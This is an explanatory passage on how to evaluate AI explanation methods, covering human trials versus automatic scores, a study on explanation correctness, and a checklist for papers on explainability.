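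A trial in one bank or shop can't show what explanations do in general, but many trials together can show more. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies included explanations, which on average did not significantly improve the decisions. This average covers many different tasks, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for loan applicants, but a bank shouldn't assume one without testing for it.

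### Can an automatic score replace the trial?

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise called task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would test whether an automatic score predicts how well people do on one specific task. If it does, they could use the score for that task. They would also test whether a property such as stability or sparsity is useful for each task, rather than assume that it is. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that such scores cannot fully replace tests with people.

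A natural score for refused applicants is the share of cases in which the top-ranked feasible change would get the applicant approved. A bank could calculate this for a new method in an afternoon. To validate the score, researchers would first need trials of several methods that differ in usefulness. Testing five methods with 390 applicants each would take 1,950 people. If the score ranked all five in the same order as the trials did, this would be good evidence for the score, because an unrelated one would match that order only once in 120 times. With three methods, an unrelated score would match once in six times.

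Deliberately varying the quality of the explanations is more efficient. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* did this in 2026 with 200 participants, who saw graphs of artificial data. A highlighted region in each graph supposedly showed what an AI had used to classify it. This region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

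People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. But accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A better score may therefore help people only over part of its range. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong rule when asked what the AI had used.

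This is good evidence that correctness can matter to people, because the groups differed only in correctness. It doesn't validate the score for loan applicants or fraud analysts, since no one needs to predict an artificial classifier's output. Validation may also be impossible for some tasks at present. If no explanation improves the fraud analysts' decisions, researchers can't compare successful methods with unsuccessful ones.

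A validated score could also stop working once researchers start to optimise it. In the loan example, a method could get a perfect score by always recommending a change that applicants had called feasible but hardly anyone would make, such as taking a second job. Researchers would have to repeat the trial from time to time, especially for methods designed to do well on the score.

### A checklist for papers

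Moshkovitz and colleagues also offer a checklist with five questions for any paper about explanations:

1. Does it define precisely what the explanation is meant to achieve?
2. Could an experiment prove its claims wrong?
3. Does it test whether the explanation matches the model, in a way that suits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Does it test the explanation with people in that setting, or with a validated score if this is impossible?

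They say a single paper may not meet all five criteria, but that earlier work has met each of them. Research on recourse is one of their examples for the first and fourth questions, because it can define its goal as the smallest feasible change that would alter a decision.

Asking the third question would have improved the fraud experiments. Neither experiment checked whether the explanations were faithful to the retailer's model. When the explanations failed to help, nobody could tell whether the attributions were wrong or whether correct attributions are useless to experienced analysts. A company deciding whether to try a better method needs to know which explanation is right.

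But reviewers using the checklist would have missed the main problems with the 2021 experiment. It had a clear goal, claims that could fail, a real use, and professional analysts working with real transactions, so it would pass every question except the third, despite its artificial fraud rate and a measure that treated a missed fraud and a rejected customer as equally bad. Reviewers would also need to ask what the researchers compared the explanation with, whether the cases were as common as in real life, who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and whether the study was large enough to detect a useful difference.
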